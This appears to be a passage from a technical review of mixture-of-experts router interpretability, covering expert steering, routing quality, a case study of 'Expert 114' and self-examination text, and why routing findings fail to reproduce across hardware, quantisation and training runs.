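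Herbst and colleagues chose the passages for their labels by multiplying the expert's gate weight by the length of its output vector, which gives exactly how far silencing the expert moves the residual stream. Engmann and colleagues found that OLMoE experts that moved the stream further mattered more for the model's output, but mainly in the last layer. A label for an expert in an earlier OLMoE layer may therefore describe the passages where the expert moves the stream most, which need not be those where the model depends on it.

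### Forcing tokens onto other experts

Athmaram and colleagues changed the routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B directly. They ran example tokens for a format or a concept through the model and recorded which expert most often ranked first in each layer. These experts formed a target path. While the model generated text, the researchers added 8 to the logit of each target expert, usually in layers 16 to 31, and let the router choose the other seven active experts. For comparison, they gave the same bias to one random expert per layer.

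The paper's format experiment used the colon, which takes one path in Python types, such as "total: int", and another in clock times. Forcing the Python colon onto the clock path made the model write strings of digits instead of types, raising digits from 9% of the output to 79%. The paper's 44-fold increase is relative to the random path, which cut digits to 2%. Relative to the normal output, the increase is about ninefold.

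Concept paths had much less effect on the text. A religion path built from Chinese tokens raised the probability of English religion words to 0.83% on neutral prompts, 7.1 times the level with a random path. On a second list of religion words, the ratio was 12.4. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the path did more than make the model repeat the words used to build it. A money path raised the probability of money words 3.6-fold, but the generated text contained no more of them than text generated with the random path.

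The researchers attribute the difference to self-reinforcement. Writing one digit makes the model more likely to write others, and the researchers suggest that concept words do not have this effect. They support this by showing that steering only the first token raised the share of digits from 9% to 21%, and steering the first four raised it to 60%.

That is good evidence of self-reinforcement for digits, but there was no matching test for concepts. The size of the initial push could also explain the difference. In a related test, the clock path gave its target tokens a probability of 46%, compared with 0.83% for religion words. At that rate per token, only about 15% of 20-token continuations would contain a religion word, so reinforcement would rarely start. Inserting a religion word into the text and counting how many follow would help decide between the two explanations.

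Besides selecting the target expert, the bias raised its gate weight to about 0.96, whereas the router's top-ranked expert normally gets about 0.42. When the researchers set the weight to 0.42 before rescaling, the religion experts still raised the probability of religion words to 3.45 times its normal level. With an equal share of 0.125, the effect disappeared. Random experts produced no increase at any weight, so the effect depends on which experts are chosen as well as on their weight.

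Of the nine concepts tested, only religion and money had strong effects, and the path for nature raised religion words while lowering nature words. In other models, the effect of steering along the religion path ranged from 3.2 times that of a random path in Qwen1.5-MoE to 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues also cite earlier work in which intervening on experts shifted safety-related behaviour.

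Steering shows what a path can do when the model is forced to use it, but not what the path does in normal use. When the researchers removed one religion expert that the router selects naturally in a single layer, the probability of religion words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a control expert, but the confidence interval included zero. The model may compensate for one missing expert, and nobody has yet removed a whole path.

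### A router designed to be read

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) studies the small cosine-routed models from *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, whose experts should be easier to interpret. Each layer has 1,024 tiny experts, each of which takes one dot product with the state and writes a multiple of one fixed vector. The router compresses the state to 64 numbers and compares it with a learned centroid for each expert using cosine similarity. Tokens and experts therefore occupy the same space, and the researchers can steer a token by adding an expert's centroid to the token's position in that space.

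Steering routing towards an expert for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of place words by 23%, and blocking an expert for time words lowered the probability of time words by 34%. Blocking experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts.

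Blocking a random expert also had no effect, but this is a weak control because only about 12 of the 1,024 experts ran on each token, so a random expert was almost certainly idle. Lu and colleagues used a much stricter control, a comparison with other active experts. Adding a centroid also changes the token's similarity to every expert in the layer, so the 321% figure is not the effect of a single expert.

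Each expert reads only one direction, so the paper calls its experts monosemantic by construction, but such an expert can still respond to several concepts. When the researchers inspected the words each expert promotes, they judged about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately polysemantic.

Steering also worked with a linear router, where it raised place words by 293%. In the same comparison, steering the cosine version raised time words by 107%. The categories differ, so these figures don't show which router is easier to steer. Ternovtsii and Bilak claim a different advantage for cosine routing, which is that a researcher can read an expert's role from its centroid.

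This is partly right. Adding the same vector to every row of a linear router doesn't change which experts are selected, but adding the same vector to every centroid generally does, so a centroid has no arbitrary shared component. Rotating all centroids and token positions together still changes nothing, so a centroid can be read only by comparing it with tokens or other centroids. The word lists come from the experts' output vectors, which a researcher could read just as easily in a model with a linear router.

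### Does the router choose the best experts?

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* tests whether a router picks the experts best suited to a token, using correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. For each token, the researchers drew 32 alternative sets of eight experts from the router's 32 highest-ranked experts by adding random noise to its logits. They ran each set in place of the router's choice and recorded the probability of the token that actually came next. The table shows results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with tokens grouped by their average probability under the alternatives.

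| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's choice was the best of 33 | Probability with the router's choice | Probability with the best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

On the most uncertain tokens, the router's choice was the best of the 33 sets less often than the 3% expected by chance. It was among the best ten 36.7% of the time, slightly above the chance rate of 30.3%. Both figures make sense if the router's choice is typical of the group, because the alternatives are random variations on its ranking, and the best and worst sets tend to differ more from its choice.

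The gap of 20.4 percentage points overstates the router's error. The researchers picked the best of many sets of experts after seeing the next token, which would have produced a gap even if the sets differed only by luck. The finding also applies only to close alternatives to the chosen experts. In the GPT-2 experiments of Mohamud and colleagues, completely random routing did far worse than learned routing.

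On uncertain tokens, the router's choice of certain experts over the closest alternatives is hardly any evidence that they suit the token better. On the easiest tokens, most sets of experts work almost equally well. The researchers found a similar pattern in three other models, though OLMoE's router did somewhat better than chance on uncertain tokens.

They attribute the problem to training. The prediction loss evaluates only the set of experts that ran, and load balancing depends only on totals, so training gives the router no signal about whether another set would have predicted a particular token better. To test this, they retrained only the last layer's router to favor sampled sets that had performed better. Success rates on competition mathematics rose slightly.

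That gain may not come from better routing on uncertain tokens. When the researchers applied the retrained router to the original model's solutions, the average probability of the next token in the most uncertain group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, although the group did not contain exactly the same tokens in both measurements.

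## The case of Expert 114 and self-examination text

In March 2026, Jeffrey William Shorthill, an independent software developer in Utah, posted on the forum LessWrong that language models route text about themselves differently from other text. He had first run models on rented GPUs ten days earlier, and the whole project cost less than $600. By June, Shorthill had narrowed the work to one expert, number 114 in layer 14 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and to the claim that its router row detects text in which the model examines itself. The published record includes results that failed as well as those that held up.

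### Ten experiments lost to prompt length

The forum post measures whole layers, not single experts. Shorthill recorded the logits of all N experts in each MoE layer, turned them into probabilities pᵢ with a softmax, and calculated the routing entropy

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ N.

Normalized entropy is 1 if every expert gets the same probability and close to 0 if one expert gets nearly all of it. In the toy layer with logits 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, it is 0.83. Swapping the logits of experts 1 and 4 changes which experts run but leaves the entropy at 0.83. Lowering expert 4's logit to −3.0 doesn't change which experts run, but the entropy falls to 0.78. Comparing entropies therefore isn't enough to tell whether the same experts ran.

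The first ten experiments used 168 prompts at 12 levels of complexity. In DeepSeek R1, the entropy averaged over a prompt's tokens rose with complexity (correlation 0.84, p = 3.9 × 10⁻⁴⁵), and two other models showed the same pattern. Shorthill then found that entropy also correlated with the number of tokens in each prompt, at 0.88. The more complex prompts were also longer, so Shorthill withdrew all ten experiments.

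The post's explanation is that entropy rises with a token's position, so longer prompts have higher averages. Suppose the entropy at position t were 0.70 + 0.001t regardless of the text. A 20-token prompt would then average 0.71, and a 200-token prompt would average 0.80.

Length and complexity rose together, so the two correlations can't show by themselves that length is the cause, and the tiny p-value rules out only chance. Shorthill's other check is more informative. At the last token of each prompt, the correlation between entropy and complexity was only 0.02. This doesn't quite fit the length explanation, since the last token of a long prompt is also in a late position and should have high entropy. It would fit if entropy were low for the first few tokens and then levelled off, because those tokens make up a larger share of a short prompt.

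### One word changed in thirty pairs

The next experiment kept the length fixed. Each prompt began with a paragraph about transformer routing in general, continued with a test paragraph, and ended by repeating the first paragraph. The two versions of the test paragraph differed in one word, with "this system" in one and "a system" in the other. Shorthill wrote 30 such pairs and added a padding token wherever the token counts didn't match. The models read the prompts but generated no text.

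The table gives the p-values from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences within pairs lean consistently in one direction.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | p at the last token | p averaged over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 512 | 10 | 0.00009 | 0.0000000056 |
| GLM-5 | 256 | 8 | 0.0005 | 0.00004 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 256 | 8 | 0.011 | none given |
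| DeepSeek R1 | 256 | 8 | none given | 0.001 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | none given | 0.021 |

The Qwen result is very consistent. In the exact version of the test, a p-value of 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ with 30 pairs means that 29 pairs moved in the same direction and the exception was one of the two smallest differences. The p-value doesn't measure the sizes of the differences, and the post doesn't list them. A rise of 0.0001 in each of those 29 pairs could give the same p-value.

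Only two of the five models showed a significant effect on both measures. Testing five models on two measures makes ten tests, and the usual correction for ten tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. At that threshold, the results for DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b are no longer significant. All five models also received the same 30 prompt pairs, so a quirk in those prompts could explain why the results agree.

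Shorthill tentatively suggests that a model's training determines whether the effect appears at the last token or in the average. V3.1 and R1 have the same architecture, but the effect was significant only at the last token in V3.1 and only in the average in R1. However, a significant result in one model and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the models differ. Shorthill also used versions of the Qwen model and both DeepSeek models compressed to about two bits per parameter, so the original models might give different results.

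### Is it self-reference?

Swapping "this" for "a" could change the routing whatever the text is about. To test this, Shorthill made the same edit in 30 pairs of texts about Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Escher's impossible staircases and similar loops, with "this paradox" in one version and "a paradox" in the other. In DeepSeek V3.1, the routing shifted one way in 14 pairs and the other way in 16 (p = 0.685).

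Shorthill then compared the two sets of differences directly, which is the right comparison. The shift was larger in the self-reference pairs, with p = 0.025 and a Cohen's d of 0.43. If the differences are normally distributed, that d means a random self-reference pair has a larger shift than a random paradox pair about 62% of the time. With 30 pairs in each set, an ordinary t-test on an effect this size would give a p of about 0.10, so the conclusion depends on the choice of test.

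A third version of the prompts used "your" instead of "this" or "a". In GLM-5, last-token entropy was higher with "your" than with "a" in 24 of 30 pairs, and higher with "this" than with "a" in 23 of 30. Entropy did not differ detectably between "this" and "your" (p = 0.40). Shorthill takes this as a sign that routing responds to what the sentence is about rather than to the particular word, but notes that the result comes from one model.

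However, "this" and "your", unlike "a", present the system as one the reader can already identify. Every prompt opens with a paragraph about transformer routing, so "this system" may refer back to the kind of system just described. The paradox pairs don't test this possibility, because their opening paragraph describes no paradox for "this paradox" to refer back to. Pairs with "this engine" and "an engine" after a paragraph about engines would test it. If they produced the same shift, the effect would come from referring back and not from self-reference.

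LessWrong's moderators rejected the post for two of the site's standard reasons. One excludes work that a language model generated, co-wrote or edited, and the other is insufficient quality for a post about AI. A note at the end of the post credits Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.4 with help on the research, validation and writing. LessWrong's policy on such writing requires submissions to be reliably true without taking much of the moderators' attention. The rejection is therefore weak evidence about whether the results are right, and neither reason identifies an error.

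### From entropy to one expert

*Qwen3.5-35B-A3B router shows specific expert for self-reflection*, an entry on the news aggregator PulseAugur, reproduces the opening of a Reddit results journal about Expert 114. The journal is dated 6 June 2026, and its author describes it as an experiment history, not a publication claim. The paper *Expert 114* is on the research archive Zenodo, and its code is in a repository under the account name "jeffreywilliamportfolio", so the paper's author is almost certainly Shorthill. The following account relies on the paper's abstract, which summarises the results without sample sizes or example texts.

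The forum post measures the entropy of a whole layer as the model reads prompts, while the paper follows one expert's router logit as the model generates text. The paper studies a register, or manner of writing suited to a particular situation, that it calls inhabited self-examination. In this register, the model writes about its own processing from the inside, as if from a point of view.

The author recovered Expert 114's router row by least squares and used it to score texts in this register and control texts with matched vocabulary. The two groups' scores differed by a Cohen's d of 3.88 and did not overlap. If scores are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means of two such groups misclassifies 2.6% of each.

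"No overlap" is less informative without the number of texts. With a d of 3.88, a control text scores higher than a self-examination text in about 0.3% of pairings. Ten texts in each group give 100 pairings, and most samples of that size would have no overlap. With a hundred in each group, the control text should score higher in about 30 of the 10,000 pairings.

The value of d also depends on whether each score is for a single token or an average over a whole text. Averaging removes much of the variation between tokens and so raises d. Suppose the register raised the logit by half a standard deviation on each token. If the tokens were independent and the texts otherwise alike, d for averages over 60 tokens would be 0.5 × √60 = 3.87. Whole texts would then be almost perfectly separable, although the two groups' single-token scores would overlap by 80%. The router selects experts one token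 at a time, so how reliably Expert 114 runs depends on the single-token d.

### Why the 21.68-fold ratio became a footnote

An earlier version of the claim relied instead on Expert 114's gate weight being 21.68 times as high in self-examination text as in the comparison text. The author now attributes the size of this ratio to top-k selection and has moved it to a footnote.

A simple model shows how the inflation works. In it, an expert's score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the expert runs whenever its score exceeds a fixed cut-off. (In a real layer, the other experts' scores set the cut-off, which varies from token to token.) The average score then rises by two standard deviations.

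| Average score relative to the cut-off | Selection rate before | Selection rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 below to 1 below | 0.13% | 15.9% | 118 |
| From 2 below to the cut-off | 2.3% | 50.0% | 22 |
| From 1 below to 1 above | 15.9% | 84.1% | 5.3 |
| From the cut-off to 2 above | 50.0% | 97.7% | 2.0 |

The shift is the same in every row, but the ratio ranges from 2 to 118 because it depends mostly on how rarely the expert ran before the shift. The expert with the largest ratio still runs on less than a sixth of the tokens afterward.

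The same ratio can also come from different shifts. An expert with an average load in this layer runs on 8/256 of tokens, or 3.1%. Raising its selection rate 21.68-fold, to 68%, takes a shift of 2.3 standard deviations. If the expert had run on 0.1% of the comparison text, the same increase would take a shift of 1.1 standard deviations and bring its rate to only 2.2% on self-examination text.

Gate weights add to the inflation. An expert's average weight is its selection rate multiplied by its average weight when selected, and both tend to rise with the score. If the weight were proportional to the distance above the cut-off, the ratio of average weights in the second row of the table would be 47 instead of 22.

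Cohen's d avoids this problem because it uses the logits before selection. But a rise shared by all 256 logits could also produce a large d, without making Expert 114 run any more often. The gate-weight ratio is evidence against such a shared rise, because it shows that the expert's logit rose relative to those of other experts. The safest figure would be a d calculated from the logit minus the layer's average logit, reported with the two selection rates.

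### Ruling out other explanations

Matching the vocabulary makes it unlikely that the row simply responds to words such as "processing" or "attention". The paper also reports what it calls a dissociation battery, a set of tests that separate the row's score from five other properties of the text:

- whether the text gives a denying or an affirming verdict
- whether the model is refusing a request or responding to a safety concern
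- the topic
- the grammatical person
- how uncertain the model is about the next token

A researcher can test whether the score merely measures the use of the first person, for example, by looking for first-person text that scores low and third-person self-examination that scores high. Either result would show that it does not. Grammatical person could still have some influence, because a router row is a weighted sum and can respond a little to several properties at once. A text that combined the first person, the topic of AI and an uncertain tone might score highly even if none of these was enough alone. Testing them in combination would show how much of the score they explain together.

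The tests in the abstract also do not control for the prompt. Someone presumably has to ask the model for self-examination text, and the row could be responding to traces of that request in later tokens' states rather than to the writing. An easy check would be to have the model read the finished texts after a neutral prompt. If the scores stayed high, the original request could not be the explanation.

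According to the paper, Expert 114's router row responds to whether the text refers to the model's own interior and how intensely the text examines that interior. In one ranking, a rock and a thermostat scored above a cat. If the row responded to how sentient the described thing seems, the cat should have scored above both, so the ranking is good evidence that the row is not a sentience detector.

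The ranking fits less well with the claim that the row responds to the model's own interior, because a rock's interior is not the model's. A text about a rock may well include more about what it is like to be something, while a text about a cat can include whiskers and mice. Rocks and thermostats are also standard examples in philosophical arguments about minds, so the model may write about them more introspectively. On either explanation, the row responds to how a subject is examined, regardless of what the subject is. The abstract names only three entities, so a cat would rank last one time in three by chance.

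### Adding the direction and forcing the gate

Two interventions bear on whether Expert 114 produces the register or only responds to it. Adding the register's direction to the residual stream past the layer-14 router made the model begin to write in the register, but forcing the router to use Expert 114 did not. The paper concludes that the expert is a readout of the register and has not been shown to control it.

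The first result suggests that the model can start writing in the register without Expert 114. If the direction is added after the router has read the state, it can't change whether the router selects the expert for that token in that layer. But once the model has written a few words of self-examination, the router may select Expert 114 for the tokens that follow, so the expert could still help keep the register going. Adding the direction while silencing the expert would settle whether it does.

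Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, found something similar in Llama 3.1, a model without experts. Dadfar used a prompting format that elicits long passages of self-examination, and identified a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes these passages from descriptive text and influences how introspective the output is. The direction was perpendicular to the known direction for refusals, which is consistent with the Expert 114 paper, where the register was also separate from refusal. But it was localised at 6.25% of the model's depth, whereas the layer in the Expert 114 paper, 14 of 40, is about a third of the way through. The register evidently doesn't need a dedicated expert, since a model without any can produce it and has a direction for it.

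Forcing Expert 114's gate failed, but that is weaker evidence than the success of adding the direction. Athmaram and colleagues found that forcing religion experts had an effect only at a high enough gate weight, and the abstract doesn't give the weight used for Expert 114. The register might also need several experts together, so forcing just one would have no effect.

The paper states that whether the expert is necessary for the self-examination register remains untested. The test would be to zero the expert's output while the model answers a request for self-examination, and see whether the register disappears but other first-person writing stays intact. Silencing another active expert with a similar gate weight would be the control. The test is practical, since Ternovtsii and Bilak both blocked experts and steered towards them in their small models.

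In continuations that degenerated, Expert 114's logit fell a few tokens before the text visibly collapsed. The model's internal state had apparently left the self-examination register while the words were still in it, as expected if the expert's router row responds to something that precedes the writing. However, many experts' logits probably change when a text is about to break down, and the abstract mentions no comparison with them.

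### No match in the larger model

The author looked for the same role in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a larger model from the same family. There, expert 114 seemed to respond to computer science, and the control that had amplified expert 114 in the smaller model suppressed it in this one.

This result is unsurprising because expert numbers are arbitrary and the two models learned their experts separately. The number doesn't transfer, but another expert in the larger model could still have the role. The paper names expert 48 as a candidate that still needs validation and calls it "softmax-side", which may refer to the model's ordinary softmax attention layers. The Qwen3.5 models combine these layers with another type called Gated DeltaNet, according to NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*.

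According to NVIDIA, the MoE models in this family also have shared experts, so even if expert 48's role were perfectly validated, that expert might account for only part of how the model writes this kind of text.

### How much "register detector" covers

The paper calls Expert 114 a register detector. The best-supported claim is that its router row responds to the register itself and not to something that accompanies it. The matched vocabulary and the five separations address this directly, and few labels for single experts have been tested against as many alternative explanations. The most important alternative explanation that remains is the prompt.

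There is also reasonable evidence that the router favours Expert 114 on self-examination text. The gate-weight ratio supports this, although its size is misleading. The two selection rates would be more useful because they would show whether the expert runs on most self-examination tokens or just somewhat more often than usual.

The abstract doesn't report what else Expert 114 does, but self-examination can hardly be its main function. If the expert has an average load and the register makes up one token in 1,000 of ordinary text, which is probably generous, those tokens would account for only 3.2% of its selections even if it ran on all of them. The register would have to make up at least 1.6% of all text to account for half. Lasy and colleagues found that the 20 features that best predicted an expert's selection fell into an average of 10.8 semantic groups in OLMoE's layer 15, much as in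 gpt-oss-20b. Expert 114 may have similarly varied functions, some perhaps unrelated to introspection.

Their scoring method would provide the missing test by measuring how well the label "self-examination from the inside" predicts which passages of ordinary text Expert 114 runs on. The label would probably score lower than predicting that the expert runs on every passage, because most of the passages it runs on would contain no self-examination. That result would be consistent with the d of 3.88. It would mean that the row separates self-examination from its matched controls, but that the router selects the expert mostly for other reasons.

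Nothing yet shows that the model uses the expert's output to write in the register, and the forced gate is weak evidence that it doesn't. "Detector" is therefore a fair word for the row if it means something whose score rises with the register, but it is misleading for the expert if it suggests that later layers rely on Expert 114 for the information that the model is examining itself.

### Why this is not evidence of machine experience

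The author states that Expert 114 is not evidence of machine experience, and the earlier post also disclaims any evidence of self-awareness. The results give good reason for this caution.

A language model learns from human writing, including diaries, fiction and philosophy written from an inner point of view. To continue such text well, the model needs some internal state that distinguishes the text from a technical manual, and a router can respond to that state. We would expect this routing whether or not the model has any experience, so finding it doesn't make experience more likely.

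The tests also show that the row's score doesn't depend on whether the text affirms or denies experience, so the score can't indicate which is true. The rock's high score is also no reason to attribute experience to rocks.

Steering experiments show that changing a model's internal state can make it claim an inner life. *Qualia based emotion steering makes LLMs attribute conscious* derived steering vectors from the states of two Qwen3 models as they read model-written stories about characters who feel an emotion that the story never names. Adding such vectors led the models to attribute inner experience and wants to themselves. The post treats this as simulated experience. Because the vectors came from stories about fictional characters, the claims are not evidence that the models had discovered something about themselves.

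Dadfar makes the stronger claim that the words models use in self-examination track their activations at the time. If so, some of these descriptions are not pure invention. But a system can report its internal state accurately without feeling anything, as a car does when it displays its engine temperature. Expert 114's logit does not show even that the reports are accurate, because it measures only what kind of text the model is writing.

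## Why routing findings fail to reproduce

A researcher checking a finding like the one about Expert 114 can get a different log of experts even when running the same model on the same texts. The result can change much more if the researcher uses a compressed copy of the model, counts different tokens or uses a model from another training run.

### Near-ties and rounding

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its total. Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit format in which the numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. In this format, (256 + 1) + 1 comes to 256, because rounding removes each 1, while 256 + (1 + 1) comes to 258.

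The order of additions depends on the hardware, the software and the batch (the requests that the hardware processes together). According to *IsoMoE* (2026), these three factors can change a model's output even when the model always picks its most probable token. On a public service, the batch size varies with the number of other users. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason such services give different answers to the same prompt.

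A tiny rounding difference can change which expert a router selects. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured the gap between the last selected expert's logit and the next one's in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median gap was 0.047 to 0.078, and 62 to 79% of the gaps were below 0.1, which is the gap between experts 2 and 3 in the toy layer. In bf16, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so two close logits in that range can round to the same value. The software's tie-breaking rule then determines which expert runs.

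The best measurements of such flips come from reinforcement learning, where developers often generate text with one program and train on it with another. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 mathematics problems with the inference engine SGLang, then passed the same text through the training engine Megatron. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens were sent to a different expert in at least one of the 48 layers. If flips were independent across layers, more than 99% of tokens would have had at least one, so some tokens are evidently more stable than others.

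These figures matter less for a claim about how often one expert is selected. If a typical flip replaces one expert out of eight, a flip in 10% of decisions changes only about 1.3% of selections. Flips also add tokens to an expert as well as removing them. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the mismatch by comparing how often each expert runs over a whole response, so these gains and losses cancel. A claim that an expert runs on one particular token is much more fragile, especially if the expert usually ranks near the cutoff. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) also found that sensitivity to small, meaningless noise depends strongly on the layer's depth.

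A flip also changes the layer's output, and so changes the states that later routers read. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes that careful precision settings did not prevent flips for tokens near a router's boundary. In a model that runs one expert per token, each flip replaces the entire routed output. To see how much routing contributed to the mismatch, Ma and colleagues made Megatron use the experts that SGLang had selected. The KL divergence between the two engines' predictions fell from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a dense Qwen model. *Relax* (2026) reports a reduction of about 38% on the same MoE model with a different measure.

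### When the text itself changes

Rounding harms reproducibility most when the model is generating text. *MarginGate* (2026) compared the answers that each of three dense models gave at different batch sizes. Where the text had been identical so far, the next token differed 0.3 to 1.3% of the time. At a rate of 0.5%, a 200-token answer would have a 37% chance of staying the same throughout. After the first difference, the two answers contain different words, so comparing their routing position by position is no longer a valid test.

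One remedy is to save the generated text and have the model read it again, although this can introduce the flips that Ma and colleagues measured. Logging the selected experts during generation is safer. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on a training system, explains that SGLang can return them along with the tokens.

Another remedy is a batch-invariant mode, in which the software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested 55 prompts whose results had previously changed with batching. In the vLLM engine's standard mode, the text changed again for 25 of them, and in batch-invariant mode it changed for none. The prompts were chosen for their instability, so 25 out of 55 is a poor estimate of how often the text would change for ordinary prompts.

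This mode can reduce throughput, by up to 52% in one case that *IsoMoE* cites. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown is why developers mostly reserve the mode for debugging and verification. The slowdown matters little in a study of a few hundred texts. However, batch invariance alone does not make different types of GPU produce the same results.

Two common checks can miss all these problems. Repeating a run on the same machine with the same batch may give identical results, as in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues, 2026), but this doesn't show what another machine would do. Comparing outputs can also miss differences in routing. Jin and colleagues point out that if two experts give the same output for a token and have the same gate weight, swapping them leaves every token probability unchanged.

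### Compressed models

Many people run large models compressed by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values before scaling. Sakthivel and colleagues compressed three models and compared their routing with that of the 16-bit originals on 100 exam-style prompts. The table gives the average number of selected experts that changed per token in each layer.

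| Model | Experts per token | Changed at 8 bits | Changed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| OLMoE | 8 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

4-bit compression changed 10% of selections in Qwen3, compared with an estimated 1.3% between two engines. Felicio found that 40 to 57% of routing decisions changed at 4 bits in OLMoE and Qwen3, even with the router left in bf16.

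Compressing the rest of a model changes the states its router receives, so even an uncompressed router selects different experts, as *GEMQ* (2026) also explains. When Sakthivel and colleagues kept OLMoE's routers at 16 bits and compressed everything else to 4 bits, routing drift fell by only a fifth, and the model's prediction loss rose slightly.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model that contains Expert 114, has been distributed with a compressed router. In May 2026, hipfire (2026), an inference engine for AMD graphics cards, released a version with the router stored at 8 bits instead of 4. The 4-bit router had caused visible failures on agent-task prompts in the related Qwen3.6 model, but had affected Qwen3.5 less. The developers checked the quality of the text, which doesn't establish that the routing matches the original model's.

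Compression also affects the recovery of router rows. A researcher who fits a row to logits from a 4-bit router recovers the rounded row, and the fit is nearly perfect even though the original row was different. Some compression methods also retrain the router. GEMQ adjusts all the router weights after compressing the experts, so its router rows can differ from the originals by more than rounding.

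Studies disagree about how much these changes in expert selection affect the output. Sakthivel and colleagues made the 16-bit OLMoE use the experts that its 4-bit copy had selected. This reproduced only 2.7% of the copy's increase in loss, and they conclude that the swapped experts are largely interchangeable. *EAC-MoE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 3-bit copies of two other models.

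| Weights | Routing | Mixtral 8x7B perplexity | DeepSeekMoE 16B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.84 | 6.51 |
| Original | From the 3-bit copy | 4.17 | 6.76 |
| 3-bit | Original | 4.21 | 6.81 |
| 3-bit | From the 3-bit copy | 4.65 | 7.17 |

Here the altered routing alone produced about 40% of the total rise in perplexity. The stronger compression probably explains part of the difference. Mixtral also runs only two experts per token, so a single swap replaces half of them. EAC-MoE transferred the copy's routing scores as well as its selections, so its test also includes changes in gate weights.

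In both studies, compression mostly affected experts near the cutoff. In OLMoE, nearly all the swaps involved the experts ranked eighth and ninth, and the top few ranks hardly ever changed. Even at 2 bits, 95.9% of the experts that dropped out of DeepSeekMoE's top 6 still ranked in the top 16 of 64. A finding about an expert that usually ranks first should therefore survive compression better than one about an expert that usually ranks eighth. Average logits should also reproduce better than selections, since a small change in a logit can reverse a selection.

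The label on a compressed model can also be wrong. Sakthivel and colleagues found that, starting with version 5 of the transformers library, a widely used compression tool silently skipped the experts and compressed only the attention weights. Two studies that report using a "4-bit" model may therefore have used very different models.

### What the log contains

Two researchers can use the same weights and still measure different things. They may record hidden states at different points, and a router row fitted to states recorded before the normalisation gain differs from the stored row. One may also study prompt tokens while the other studies generated tokens, and the two kinds can use different experts.

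Leaving out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, can greatly change the generated text. When Felicio asked instruction-tuned models to continue raw text without a template, at least 99% of the Gemma models' outputs and 51% of one Qwen model's outputs became highly repetitive. Placing the text inside the template solved the problem. These were dense models, but if an MoE model repeated itself in this way, its routing log would mostly show how it routed a few phrases.

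Padding can distort a log in a similar way. Software often adds dummy tokens to short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. These made up about 24% of the tokens in the experiments of Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. If an expert runs on 3.1% of real tokens and on all the padding, a log with that much padding would show a selection rate of 26%, more than eight times the expert's rate on real tokens.

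An effect can appear or disappear depending on whether logits are measured at the last token or averaged over all tokens. If a logit rises by 2 at the last of 50 tokens and nowhere else, the average rises by only 0.04. Differences in length can also produce an apparent effect in the average, as Shorthill's first ten experiments showed.

### Expert numbers are arbitrary

If a researcher swaps experts 5 and 9 in one layer, along with their router rows and biases, the router gives each expert the same score as before. The same experts run with the same gate weights, and their weighted sum is unchanged. Only the expert numbers in the routing log differ. The experts in a layer of 256 can be arranged in 256! ways, and every arrangement gives the same model.

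Training doesn't tie an expert's role to its number, so two runs that start from different random weights will generally assign the same role to differently numbered experts. Unlike the larger Qwen3.5 model, fine-tuned and compressed copies of Expert 114's model start from its weights, so they normally keep its numbering.

Router rows from separate training runs aren't directly comparable, because the order of the coordinates in the residual stream is arbitrary as long as every part of the model uses the same order. Two rows that respond to exactly the same property can therefore have a cosine similarity near zero.

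### Do the same roles return?

Ternovtsii and Bilak trained small models with 256 experts per layer from three random seeds, which set the starting weights. Overall measures of specialisation barely changed between seeds. One measure of how closely routing followed token identity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.515 with a standard deviation of 0.006. In both types of routing they tested, language-model judges classified 44 to 54% of the experts as specialising in syntax, such as punctuation or word endings.

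But the researchers did not match individual experts between seeds. One model could have a single expert for month names, while another could split them between an expert for dates and an expert for capitalised words. Both models could still have the same average specialisation.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compares individual experts across two models trained from different seeds, each with 1,024 tiny experts per layer. It matches each expert in one model to the expert in the other with the most similar weights. The average cosine similarity of these matches was 0.107, no better than the 0.116 expected by chance. This result is expected even if the experts do the same jobs, because the coordinates of the two models are arbitrary.

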